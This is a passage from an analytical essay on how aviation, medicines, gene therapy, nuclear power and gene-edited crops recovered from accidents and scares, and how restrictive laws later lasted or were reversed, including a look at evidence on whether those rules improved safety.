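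That law, the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, also dealt with a conflict of interest in crash investigations. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting. The Department of Commerce, which ran the radio beacons that pilots relied on, investigated the crash and blamed the airline. A Senate committee blamed the department. The 1938 act gave investigations to a separate board, whose work passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board two years later.

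In an *independent accident investigation*, the people who look for the cause of a crash do not run the system that may have caused it. Investigators collect the wreckage and recordings, reconstruct the event and publish a "probable cause". Because they do not punish anyone, and American law keeps their official report out of lawsuits for damages, airlines and crews have less to lose by cooperating. The same reasoning later led to confidential reporting of minor errors.

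The Grand Canyon collision of 30 June 1956, which killed all 128 people on board two airliners, was the most important test of these arrangements. The aircraft had left Los Angeles three minutes apart, and their planned altitudes differed by 2,000 feet. One crew asked to climb to the other's altitude. Controllers refused, but they then allowed the aircraft to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which brought it to that same altitude. Under visual flight rules, the pilots had to watch for each other. A controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both aircraft were at 21,000 feet and expected to reach the same line at 10:31, but did not warn them because the rules did not require it.

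The Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time. Its report listed several possible reasons, including that air traffic control lacked the equipment and staff to give better warnings, but made no recommendations. The board could point to these shortages partly because another agency ran air traffic control. But the board was not fully independent, because it wrote the rules of the air, including the rule that let pilots rely on their eyes.

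Reform was already under way before the collision. A 1955 study had called the need for better air traffic management critical, and President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis as an adviser to prepare a plan. *Air Law*, a law-review note on the 1958 legislation, dates the appointment to February 1956, four months before the collision. Mid-air collisions were already fairly common. The FAA (2022) counts 65 in the United States from 1950 to 1955, while the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* gives 80, but none had involved two large airliners.

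Funds for airway facilities rose first, from $16 million in the 1956 financial year to $75 million in 1957. In May 1957 Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency, and that August Congress passed an act creating a temporary board to modernise the airways. The act set the board to expire in June 1960 and called for a plan for a permanent agency by January 1959. The airlines' trade association endorsed the idea in November 1957.

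Two more collisions, both between a military jet and an airliner, killed 61 people in April and May 1958. The day after the second, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create the Federal Aviation Agency, and 33 senators had sponsored it by the next day. Eisenhower signed it on 23 August. The new agency took over most of the Civil Aeronautics Board's power to write safety rules, while the board kept sole responsibility for determining the probable cause of accidents. This made the board a more independent investigator than it had been in 1956.

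Aviation's growth hardly slowed. In 1958, American airlines began flying jets, and more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea for the first time. Collisions did not stop at once. One over New York killed 134 people in 1960, and another in North Carolina killed 82 in 1967, but neither led to serious calls to ground the airlines.

The Grand Canyon collision also sped up changes already under way, so it is not evidence for the institutional view alone. Without it, Congress would probably still have created something like the FAA, perhaps a few years later. Institutions do more to explain what kind of change followed. The plan under consideration in 1956 was for a better air traffic system, and the airlines, which stood to gain from one, supported it.

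### Medicines

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the flavour and appearance of its "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but did not test its toxicity, and no law required such a test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

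President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Reformers had been trying to pass a new food and drug law since 1933, but the early bills were mainly about labels, advertising and cosmetics. After the elixir deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it, which turned out to be the most important part of the law. Here the incident seems to have changed the law's content as well as its timing.

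The FDA's review power was weak on paper, because a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that a German firm had introduced in 1957 and that many women took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, found the evidence of safety inadequate. Each time she told the company that its application was incomplete, the 60 days started again. She then read a report that the drug might damage nerves, and asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. The company was still pressing for approval in November 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects and the German maker withdrew it.

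Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, many of whose mothers had taken tablets that the company gave to doctors for supposed trials. West Germany had no review before sale comparable to the FDA's, and people there could buy the drug without a prescription. A different FDA official might well have let the application through, but Kelsey could delay it only because a law more than twenty years old required the review.

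The law that followed the thalidomide scandal had surprisingly little to do with what had gone wrong. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug companies and their prices since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until *The Washington Post* reported in July 1962 how close Americans had come to a disaster. Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments that October, without most of the price controls that had started the effort. Companies now had to prove from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval instead of for a deadline to pass. They also had to obtain patients' consent in trials, with some exceptions. The FDA had delayed thalidomide because of doubts about its safety, which the 1938 act already covered. Kefauver's reformers had wanted proof of effectiveness before the scandal, and the scandal gave them the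 votes to require it.

This crisis law is restrictive and has lasted for more than sixty years, but the drug industry has grown enormously under it. Economists dispute how many useful medicines it delayed. Approval helps a company sell its drug because doctors and insurers trust the FDA's review. Large firms that know how to run trials also have an advantage over newcomers. The law now has many defenders, as the theory of lock-in predicts, but it still serves its original purpose, so its survival is weak evidence of lock-in.

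Even thalidomide returned to medical use. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, under strict rules to prevent its use in pregnancy. A law banning the drug by name would have made these approvals harder.

Other countries' responses to thalidomide partly count against the institutional view. Britain set up a committee to review new drugs in 1963 and passed a full medicines law in 1968. West Germany passed one requiring proof of safety and effectiveness in 1976. Existing institutions largely determined which countries suffered most from the drug and how quickly they changed their laws, but the laws ended up fairly similar.

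### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting working genetic material into a patient's cells, often with a virus as the carrier. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers infused a modified cold virus into the artery leading to his liver. His immune system reacted severely, his organs failed, and he died four days after the infusion.

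Congress held hearings but passed no new gene-therapy law. The FDA inspected the trial and found that Gelsinger's ammonia level had been too high for him to take part, that the consent form had not mentioned the deaths of monkeys given a similar treatment, and that researchers had not promptly reported earlier patients' side effects. In January 2000 it suspended all the gene-therapy trials at the university's institute. Some trials elsewhere also stopped, and that March the government announced closer monitoring of the whole field. The 1962 law that followed the thalidomide scandal had given the FDA the clear authority over drug trials that it used to respond to Gelsinger's death. Because the agency had ordered the suspension itself, it could lift it without a vote in Congress.

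Progress was slow in the following years, and investors lost interest. The lead researcher, James Wilson, had a financial stake in a company connected with the work, which added to the scandal, and he later agreed not to lead human trials until 2010. Gene therapy then had a second accident. From 1999, doctors in Paris, and later in London, treated 20 boys born with almost no immune system. Most of them gained a working one, the field's first convincing success. But five developed leukaemia because the virus had inserted the new gene next to one that can cause cancer, and one of the five died. In January 2003 the FDA paused nearly thirty American trials that used similar viruses.

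A fair guess is that Gelsinger's death delayed gene therapy by a few years and that most of the wait was for better viruses. A 1995 review for the National Institutes of Health had already concluded that researchers were overselling gene therapy and had not yet shown that it worked in any patient. The crash in biotechnology shares in 2000 would have made money scarce even without the death. Researchers worldwide kept starting roughly a hundred gene-therapy trials a year, so the field did not stop.

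Some of those viruses came from Wilson's laboratory, which had turned to adeno-associated viruses because they usually provoke a milder immune reaction. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. In August 2017 the FDA approved a leukaemia treatment that uses genetically modified immune cells, and that December it approved a treatment for an inherited form of blindness. A treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, which often kills children before the age of two, followed in 2019 and uses a virus that Wilson's group discovered.

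In 2025 two teenage boys with muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an approved gene therapy. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. It let them resume within days for patients who could still walk, and later limited the approved use to that group. Other gene therapies stayed on the market. By then the field had treatments that plainly worked and families who would fight to keep them, neither of which it had in 1999.

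### Conditions for recovery

A technology seems more likely to recover from an accident when people can see its benefits, investigators can find and fix the cause, the public trusts the investigators, and no substitute is ready to take over.

| Condition | Riverboats | Aviation | Medicines | Gene therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in 1999; yes later |
| Cause found and fixed | Largely found by 1836; much improved after 1852 | Usually, though slowly for collisions | Yes | Partly, with new viruses |
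| Trusted investigator | Outside scientists, then the inspectors | A separate board | The regulator | The regulator |
| No ready substitute | True until the railways | False: trains and ships | True for sulfanilamide, false for thalidomide | False for Gelsinger, true for many later patients |

Visible benefits are the explanation that best fits these cases. Riverboat passengers and patients took the risk themselves and benefited directly, and most of them wanted the technology made safer rather than abolished. Gene therapy is a partial exception, and it took longest to recover. European shoppers in the 1990s had no such reason to accept genetically modified soybeans, which tasted the same as ordinary ones and saved them little or no money. Nuclear power is similar, because electricity from a reactor is no different from electricity from coal, and people living near a plant bear more of the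 risk than most of those who use its power.

Finding the cause of an accident matters less than one might expect. Investigators understood the Three Mile Island accident within months, and utilities changed their training and equipment, but this did not bring back reactor orders. Good research on steamboat boiler explosions went unused for sixteen years. A known cause probably helps only when somebody has the power to make operators fix it. The BSE scare was even harder for seed companies because modified soybeans had no fault for them to repair.

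Of these technologies, only aviation had a separate investigation board, so the case for an independent investigator is weaker than aviation's reputation suggests. Steamboat inspectors investigated accidents on boats they had certified, and the FDA investigated trials it had allowed to go ahead. Trust may still be necessary, but people can trust a regulator that investigates its own field if it has had a recent success, as the FDA had with thalidomide. An independent board is probably most useful when the government runs part of the system, as it does with air traffic control.

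A technology can recover even when substitutes exist, but a substitute seems to matter when it does the same job about as well. Airlines recovered while trains and ships were available, but those were much slower. Many other sedatives were available, and thalidomide never returned as one. It came back only for illnesses where doctors had few good alternatives.

Whether a technology has visible benefits and substitutes depends more on the product than on any institution, which is a problem for the strong form of the institutional view. Institutions seem to explain the speed and kind of legal change better than they explain whether people still want the technology.

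### Cases chosen because they recovered

These four technologies are on the list because they recovered. Others with good institutions may have died after an early accident without anyone writing about those institutions. The four recoveries therefore cannot show how often technologies recover, or that any condition is enough for recovery. They can still show that a condition is unnecessary, since that takes only one technology that recovered without it. This makes aviation useful evidence about substitutes, and medicines and gene therapy useful evidence about separate investigators.

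Comparisons within a case are also less affected by this problem, because they include examples that nobody chose for having turned out well. The 1838 steamboat act failed, although steamboat regulation eventually succeeded, and factory boilers went without strong rules for decades while riverboats had them.

The passenger airship, which is not on the list, is a good test of the view that institutions decide. The *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras, though most of those aboard survived. The Department of Commerce, which also investigated airline crashes at the time, investigated the fire. The airship had a visible benefit, as it crossed the Atlantic in less than half the time a fast liner took. Using helium, which does not burn, would have removed the main danger. But the United States controlled nearly all the world's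 helium and would not sell it to Nazi Germany, and by 1939 aeroplanes were carrying passengers across the Atlantic faster. The airship business never recovered, although no law banned it.

Airliners and airships had the same American regulator and the same investigators in the same decade, so those institutions cannot explain why only airliners survived. The helium embargo was a political decision, but aeroplanes would probably have replaced airships within a few years even without it.

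All four recoveries are also American, which makes it hard to separate the effect of American institutions from that of the technologies. Boilers allow some comparison between countries. France required pressure tests for high-pressure boilers from 1823, fifteen years before the first American act. Britain relied heavily on private inspection and insurance for factory boilers, and from 1882 held official inquiries into explosions. The three countries dealt with the same hazard in different ways, as the institutional view predicts, but all three went on using steam.

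## How long the rules last: reversals in nuclear power and gene editing

A restrictive law that remains after the scare behind it has passed is evidence for the view that early incidents set the path of regulation, while one that is repealed as soon as energy prices rise or a new government takes office suggests that ordinary politics mattered more. Until recently there were few reversals to study. Then Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out in May 2025, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 the European Union loosened its law on gene-edited plants and Italy's parliament voted to bring back nuclear power.

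The table counts the years from each restriction to the first decision that clearly loosened it. "So far" means up to late 2026.

| Restriction | Incident behind it | Loosened | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU halt on approving modified crops, 1999 | Food scares | 2004 | 5 | New labelling and tracing rules |
| Japan's 40-year limit on reactors, 2012 | Fukushima | 2023 | 11 | Fuel costs, climate policy |
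| Belgian phase-out, 2003 | No single one | 2025 | 22 | Gas prices; Greens left government |
| EU rules as applied to gene-edited plants, 2001 | Food scares | 2026 | 25 | A new technique that farmers and seed firms wanted |
| Swedish phase-out, 1980 | Three Mile Island | 2010 | 30 | Climate policy; a party changed sides |
| Italian exit, 1987 | Chernobyl | 2026 | 39 | Energy security, climate policy |
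| Swiss ban on new reactors, 2018 | Fukushima | Not yet | 8 so far | Popular vote expected |
| German phase-out, 2002 | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Briefly, in 2010 | 24 so far | |
| EU rules on older modified crops, 2001 | Food scares | No | 25 so far | |
| Austrian ban, 1978 | None | No | 48 so far | |

These numbers depend heavily on the start date used. Italians voted against nuclear power a second time in 2011, three months after Fukushima, so their exit could count as 15 years old instead of 39. The EU's definition of a genetically modified organism dates from 1990, and counting from then would add 11 years to both entries that start in 2001.

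### Belgium and Italy

Belgium's phase-out came from a coalition agreement with the Green party, as S&P Global recounts, and did not follow an accident. It banned new reactors and limited existing ones to forty years. Parliament passed amendments in 2013 and 2015 that gave two of the oldest reactors another ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian government in talks to take over nuclear power plants*.

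Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then drove up gas and electricity prices, and the Belgian government extended the lives of its two newest reactors by a decade. It kept the phase-out law because it depended on the Greens. A coalition without them took office in early 2025 and quickly agreed on repeal, according to The Brussels Times' *'A new energy era': Belgium officially overturns nuclear exit law*. The Brussels Times' *House approves end to nuclear phase-out legislation* reports that only the Greens voted against repeal that May, while two left-wing parties abstained.

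Italy has moved more slowly. About 80% of voters backed the 1987 referendum, according to Vinciguerra's *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum* (2026). In a June 2021 poll cited in World Nuclear News' *Italian government introduces draft bill on nuclear energy*, a third of Italians favoured reconsidering nuclear power, and more than half would not rule out new kinds of reactor. Parliament passed a motion in favour of nuclear power in 2023, and the Senate gave final approval to a nuclear energy law on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51.

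Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains that the law gives the government twelve months to write the rules, starting once the president has signed it and it has appeared in the official gazette. The law itself does not authorise any plant or choose any site. Il Giornale's *Via libera alle nuove centrali* (2026) reported that ministers promised the rules by December. The energy minister hopes for a first plant in 2033 or 2034, but Italy still has nowhere to store the waste from its old plants because no community in a suitable area has volunteered to take it.

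### Sweden and Switzerland

Sweden was supposed to close its last reactor by 2010. In June of that year, parliament instead voted by 174 to 172 to let utilities replace old reactors with new ones on the same sites. The Centre Party, which had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, made the vote possible by accepting a compromise with its coalition partners that also promised more renewable energy. Sweden removed the limits on sites and on the number of reactors at the start of 2024, and in 2025 parliament agreed to lend money for new reactors and guarantee a price for their electricity.

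Switzerland is still deciding whether to lift its ban on new nuclear plants. In 2017, 58% of voters approved an energy law that included the ban, which took effect in 2018. Conservative and business groups launched the "Stop the Blackout" initiative in March 2024, and the government responded with a milder proposal to remove the ban by ordinary law. Brussels Signal's *Switzerland wants to overturn ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) attributes the Senate's support to the Centre Party, which had objected to the proposal during the consultation.

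The lower house first voted 100 to 97 to send the proposal back and ask who would pay for new plants, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Parliament wants funding details on nuclear power*. It then approved the change by 108 to 87, as World Radio Switzerland's *Parliament now says yes to nuclear power* reported. The Greens plan to force a referendum, probably in early 2027, so the ban still applies. If voters remove it, it will have lasted only about nine years.

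An older Swiss rule is a rare test of a sunset clause. In 1990, four years after Chernobyl, voters approved a ten-year ban on new reactors. It expired on schedule, and in 2003 voters refused to renew it. Italy's exit from nuclear power, which had no end date, began at about the same time and lasted almost four times as long. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the gap is consistent with the idea that some restrictions last because of inattention and the effort of repeal.

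### Germany and Japan

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, only three and a half months later than planned, although it had depended more heavily on Russian gas than most of its neighbours. The Christian Democrats wanted to re-examine the decision, but their 2025 coalition agreement with the Social Democrats did not change the phase-out. Demolition crews brought down the cooling towers of the Gundremmingen plant that October.

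After the accident, a Japanese government wanted to end nuclear power by the 2030s, but it lost office in December 2012, and Japan never passed a law to do so. Japan did create a new regulator and require every reactor to meet tougher standards before restarting. The first restarted in August 2015, and by the end of 2024 fourteen of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident were running again. A 2012 law also limited reactors to forty years of operation, with one extension of up to twenty. Parliament loosened this limit in 2023 by letting owners exclude years when a reactor had stood idle for safety reviews.

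Japan, where the accident happened, has brought back part of its nuclear industry, while Germany, about 9,000 kilometres away, has given up nuclear power entirely. Japan had little domestic fuel and no large party that had been committed to a phase-out for decades, which probably mattered more than how close people lived to Fukushima.

### The American regulator

The United States had no national ban to repeal, so reformers tried to change the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor design, which would help reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The ADVANCE Act passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. It cut fees for companies that want to license advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear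 power.

In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It gave the commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, just over half the average time that a construction permit alone took after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Trump also gave the commission until November 2026 to finish revising its rules, and told it to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer.

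The order blames the commission for how few reactors the country has built since 1978, but leaves out the weak demand and expensive borrowing of the 1970s. A later president could withdraw the order, though rules the commission has already adopted would be harder to undo.

A restriction can last even if no accident prompted it. Strict American licensing began years before Three Mile Island and lasted about half a century before this overhaul, longer than the Belgian phase-out or the Italian exit.

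### How edited plants came under the old rules

Breeders have long created new plant varieties by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the plants with useful mutations. Gene editing can make a similar change at a chosen place in the plant's DNA. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012, eleven years after the EU adopted its main directive on genetically modified organisms.

A French union of small farmers and eight other groups went to court over a French rule that exempted organisms produced by mutation from that directive. The EU's highest court ruled on the case in July 2018. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), all plants produced by deliberate mutation count as modified organisms, because the process alters genes in a way that does not occur naturally. The court held that the directive exempts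 older methods with a long safety record, but not methods that appeared after 2001, because these might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes and could produce new varieties much faster.

An edited plant therefore needed the same approval as a soybean with a bacterial gene, while a variety produced by random irradiation needed no such approval. The judges were applying the precautionary principle, which legislators had put into the directive in 2001, soon after the food scares. Those scares thus affected the regulation of gene editing, which had frightened nobody in the 1990s because it hardly existed.

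### What the 2026 regulation changes

Changing the result by legislation took eight years. In a 2021 study, the European Commission concluded that the old law was unfit for some edited plants, partly because laboratories often cannot tell them from conventional ones. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, and Parliament and the member states finally agreed in June 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) exempts "category 1" plants, which nature or ordinary breeding could also have produced, from risk assessment as modified organisms. Food made from these plants needs no special label, but seed bags do, and organic farmers cannot use the seeds. Authorities must first confirm that a plant qualifies. It can have at most 20 changes per copy of its genome, so bread wheat, with six copies,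 can have up to 120. Each change can add or replace up to 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number. Longer insertions must come from plants that breeders could already cross with the crop.

All other edited plants stay under the old approval, tracing and labelling rules, with some simplifications. The same rules cover any edited plant designed to tolerate weedkiller or make a known insecticide, however small the genetic change. The regulation's stated reasons are the danger of resistant weeds and harm to pollinators. But weedkiller tolerance and insecticide production are also the two traits that made modified soybeans and maize notorious in the 1990s.

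For now, even category 1 plants remain under the old rules. According to the European Commission, the new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Two lawsuits could still overturn it. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports challenges by the Slovak government before the Court of Justice and by a group led by German organic breeders before the EU's General Court. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GMO-free food sector, urged the Austrian government to join Slovakia's lawsuit.

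The older rules for crops with genes from unrelated species remain in place, and according to the regulation's preamble, there is no sign that they need adapting. Governments can still forbid farmers to grow approved crops, a power that more than half of them used after 2015. Edited farm animals and microbes also stay under the old rules, and *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) counts their omission among the reform's limits. Even an Austrian conservative who welcomed the new law stressed that old-style genetic modification would remain banned in Austria (APA-OTS, *Bernhuber pocht auf praxistaugliche Umsetzung bei neuen Züchtungsmethoden*, 2026).

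### Legal again, but hard to rebuild

Rebuilding an industry is harder than repealing the law that restricted it, because it requires engineers, suppliers and someone willing to risk billions. In the fifteen years after Sweden's parliament allowed new reactors, no utility started building one. Owners closed four old reactors by the end of 2020, mainly because electricity was cheap and upgrades were expensive.

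Belgium has repealed its phase-out law, but only two of its seven reactors still run, according to ThePrint. Their operator, the French company Engie, has said for years that nuclear power no longer fits its strategy, Brussels Signal reports in *Belgium takes over entire nuclear fleet from Engie in surprise move* (2026). So in April 2026 the government halted the dismantling of the five closed reactors and began talks on buying the whole fleet. Despite the article's headline, the takeover was not yet settled, because the letter the two sides had signed did not commit either of them to a sale.

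Swiss utilities are also reluctant to build new plants. Nuclear Engineering International estimates that one would cost 15–25 billion francs and need state support. Axpo, which operates 60% of the country's nuclear capacity, has no plans to build one even if the ban is lifted, a spokesperson said in the magazine's article *Switzerland moves to lift nuclear ban*.

The bans do not explain all of this, because a long pause in construction causes much of the harm even when it results from a lack of orders. No law had prohibited the two reactors that American regulators approved in Georgia in 2012, but they started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. American companies had barely built a reactor in a generation, and the supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during the project.

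Japan recovered faster than the others in this group because it had kept many of its reactors and their staff. This suggests that how a government treats its existing plants matters more than whether it bans new ones. Restarting a mothballed reactor is cheaper than restarting one whose cooling towers have been demolished.

Gene-edited seeds should be easier to adopt than nuclear power, because a European breeder can license a variety developed elsewhere and cross it with local plants, without a twenty-year construction project. Some expertise has left Europe, though. The German chemical company BASF announced in 2012 that it was moving its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina because too many European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology.

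### Why the laws changed when they did

In the 2020s, Belgium and Italy acted within a year and a half of each other to end restrictions that were 22 and 39 years old, and the Swiss parliament turned against a ban that was only eight. If age alone explained these reversals, the laws would have been closer in age, so something during that decade must have contributed to all of them.

Energy prices and war are possible causes of the reversals, but comparing Belgium with Germany suggests that a price shock ends a ban only when no governing party can veto repeal. Euronews (2026) attributes the failure of Belgium's phase-out partly to the price surge of 2022, and adds that a new crisis in the Middle East had pushed up electricity prices by more than 50% by the time the government announced its talks with Engie. The Swiss energy minister also cited the war in Ukraine. Germany suffered the same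 shock in 2022, when both the Belgian and German governments included Greens, and neither country repealed its phase-out law that year. By mid-2025 both countries had new coalitions, and only Belgium's had no party committed to the phase-out. The comparison is imperfect because Germany also had no running reactors left to save.

Climate policy gave Swedish politicians who had opposed nuclear power a respectable reason to change their minds. That makes it a better explanation for Sweden's 2010 vote, which war cannot explain. The Italian law also lists decarbonisation among its aims, alongside energy independence. But climate policy works slowly on its own. Belgium passed its phase-out in 2003, when governments had been negotiating about the climate for over a decade.

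New products gave politicians another way to relax the rules. Italy's government talks mainly about small modular reactors, which would be partly built in factories, and the 2021 poll suggests that Italians are more open to new designs than to nuclear power in general. In the EU, legislators could ease restrictions on gene-edited plants without telling voters that they had been wrong about modified soybeans. But this kind of reform leaves the original restriction in place, and may even strengthen it, because the companies with the most to gain from change have got what they wanted.

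Generational change probably explains less than people assume. More than 90% of those who voted in Italy in 2011 opposed nuclear power, and fifteen years is far too short for new voters to replace them. Either many people changed their minds or parliament changed its position before the public did. The Swiss referendum should be more informative, because the same electorate will vote on a similar question about ten years after the first vote.

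### Permanent, or lasting decades?

The nuclear bans are the clearest examples of rules that lasted decades. The Belgian, Swedish and Italian restrictions lasted between 22 and 39 years. Some American states also had bans, usually tied to the lack of a place for nuclear waste. Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed theirs between 2016 and 2022, after 26 to 43 years. Milder or temporary measures, such as Japan's age limit and the EU's halt on approvals, were loosened or lifted much sooner.

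An average length for these restrictions would be misleading. Bans that are still in force, like Germany's, have no final length yet, and some will turn out to be very long, so counting only their length to date pulls the average down. But people tend to forget restrictions that ended after two or three years, so a list like this one will include too few of them, which pushes the average up.

"Slow to reverse" describes the industries better than the laws, several of which lasted decades and were then reversed within months of a change of government. Italy has not produced nuclear power commercially since the 1980s, so even a successful revival would follow a gap of more than forty-five years.

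Most of the rules in these cases can't be called permanent, but some perhaps can. The EU's rules on older modified crops have survived a reform of the law that contains them, and no government seems eager to attempt another. Austria's ban on nuclear power is even older. In November 1978, voters rejected a finished plant at Zwentendorf by less than one percentage point, and parliament banned nuclear electricity the next month, about four months before the Three Mile Island accident.

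## Whether restrictive rules made technologies safer

Austria never started its reactor at Zwentendorf, so the reactor never endangered anyone. But utilities built a power station at nearby Dürnrohr to replace it, and that station burned coal for about three decades.

A rule can make a product safer and still leave people worse off, either because they switch to something more dangerous or because the rule delays a safer design. Researchers usually study one of these effects at a time, which is partly why studies of the same restrictions can reach opposite conclusions.

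### Longer reviews and safer reactors

American nuclear plant operators must report events such as safety system failures and unexpected reactor shutdowns to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. Benson counted the monthly reports for 115 reactors from 1984, when the reporting criteria became the same for all plants, to 2020. Reactors whose operating licence reviews took 1% longer had about 0.4% fewer reports a month.

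The total effect is large because the average review lengthened from 21 months for applications made before the Calvert Cliffs ruling to 82 months for those made after it. By Benson's estimate, a review 3.9 times as long is associated with 42% fewer reports (3.9 to the power of −0.4 is about 0.58).

Slowly licensed reactors may have differed in other ways, so Benson compared reactors in the same month and adjusted for their age, size and type of owner, their builders' experience, state politics and the number of reports from similar reactors. The estimate ranged from 0.27% to 0.51% with other sets of controls.

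Benson states that the method does not establish causation. A careful utility might have spent longer answering the regulator's questions and also run its plant better afterwards. The reports also rarely concern serious events, so 42% fewer reports does not mean a 42% lower risk of a meltdown.

Other kinds of scrutiny had no visible benefit. Reactors were no safer if their construction permits had taken longer, or if the state government had filed more documents in the case. Benson suspects that states mainly objected to where a plant was, which has little to do with how well it runs. As for construction permits, the biggest design improvements, such as better emergency cooling, applied to all reactors at once, so comparing reactors cannot show their effect.

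The differences between reactors are small compared with how much they all improved. For a typical reactor, operators filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. Licensing history can't explain that drop, because a reactor's licensing history didn't change over that period.

### Fewer emergency shutdowns after Three Mile Island

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examines unplanned outages at 47 American nuclear plants from 1976 to 1991. Most of these outages began with a "scram", in which control rods drop into the core within seconds to stop the reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment and relies on safety systems that could fail, so a plant with many scrams is more likely to have a serious accident.

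Plants spent more time out of service after the 1979 accident, which would reduce the number of outages even if nothing had become safer. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk of an outage while a plant was running, using 5,349 periods of operation and allowing for the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous shutdown. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91.

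The Three Mile Island accident prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to inspect plants more closely and require better control rooms and training. In response to the accident, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected its members' plants and spread the lessons from their failures. The number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. In the late 1980s, the commission also kept several badly run plants shut for years.

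These reforms applied to all American plants, so the 47 plants have no comparison group. David and colleagues instead base their argument on when the plants improved and which improved most. Plants normally improve quickly when they are new and then level off, but these improved faster in their second decade, once the reforms had had time to work. The gains were also largest at the worst plants. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, against three of the 15 with the lowest. Some of that difference could be early bad luck evening out, but then the plants with the best early luck should have got worse, and they didn't.

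I find this fairly persuasive as evidence about outages, but outages are an imperfect guide to the risk of a meltdown.

Before the accident, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants, but it had the same valve flaw as the damaged reactor beside it.

The reforms also recovered some of their cost. The 27 plants that improved significantly had a combined 125 fewer days of unplanned outages a year, which saved about $48 million a year on replacement electricity.

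### The life-years lost to coal smoke

Makarin and colleagues estimate that Chernobyl cost the world 318 million years of life, because countries burned fossil fuels instead of building reactors. The calculation has five steps:

1. They start from their estimate that the world is missing 389 reactors.
2. Using satellite data from 2001 to 2020, they measure how much the haze over the nearest city fell when a nuclear plant opened. Leaving out China, where the effect was larger, it fell by nearly a fifth.
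3. They convert haze into fine particles with a NASA method.
4. They convert fine particles into life expectancy with the Air Quality Life Index, a tool from the University of Chicago.
5. They multiply by the number of people affected. One plant saves about 816,000 years of life, so 389 save about 318 million.

The United States accounts for 141 million of these years and Britain for 33 million. The 2024 draft is preliminary, and Makarin and colleagues caution against taking the total literally, partly because their pollution data begin in 2001, when a new plant may have replaced more or less fossil fuel than it would have in the 1980s.

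The total is probably much too high. Step 1 counts reactors, but step 2 measures the effect of a whole power station, and many stations have two or more reactors. If the missing reactors had been built in pairs, the total would be roughly half as large. The life-expectancy figures also apply to people who breathe cleaner air all their lives, whereas many of the missing reactors would have opened only recently. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who publicised the estimate on Marginal Revolution, also thought the pollution index was somewhat high.

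The estimate depends even more on how many reactors Chernobyl stopped. American utilities had so few on order in 1986 that the accident could have stopped at most twelve. At 816,000 years of life per plant, twelve plants come to about 10 million years, not 141 million. The accident may have discouraged later orders, but it was only one of several deterrents, as Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also argues.

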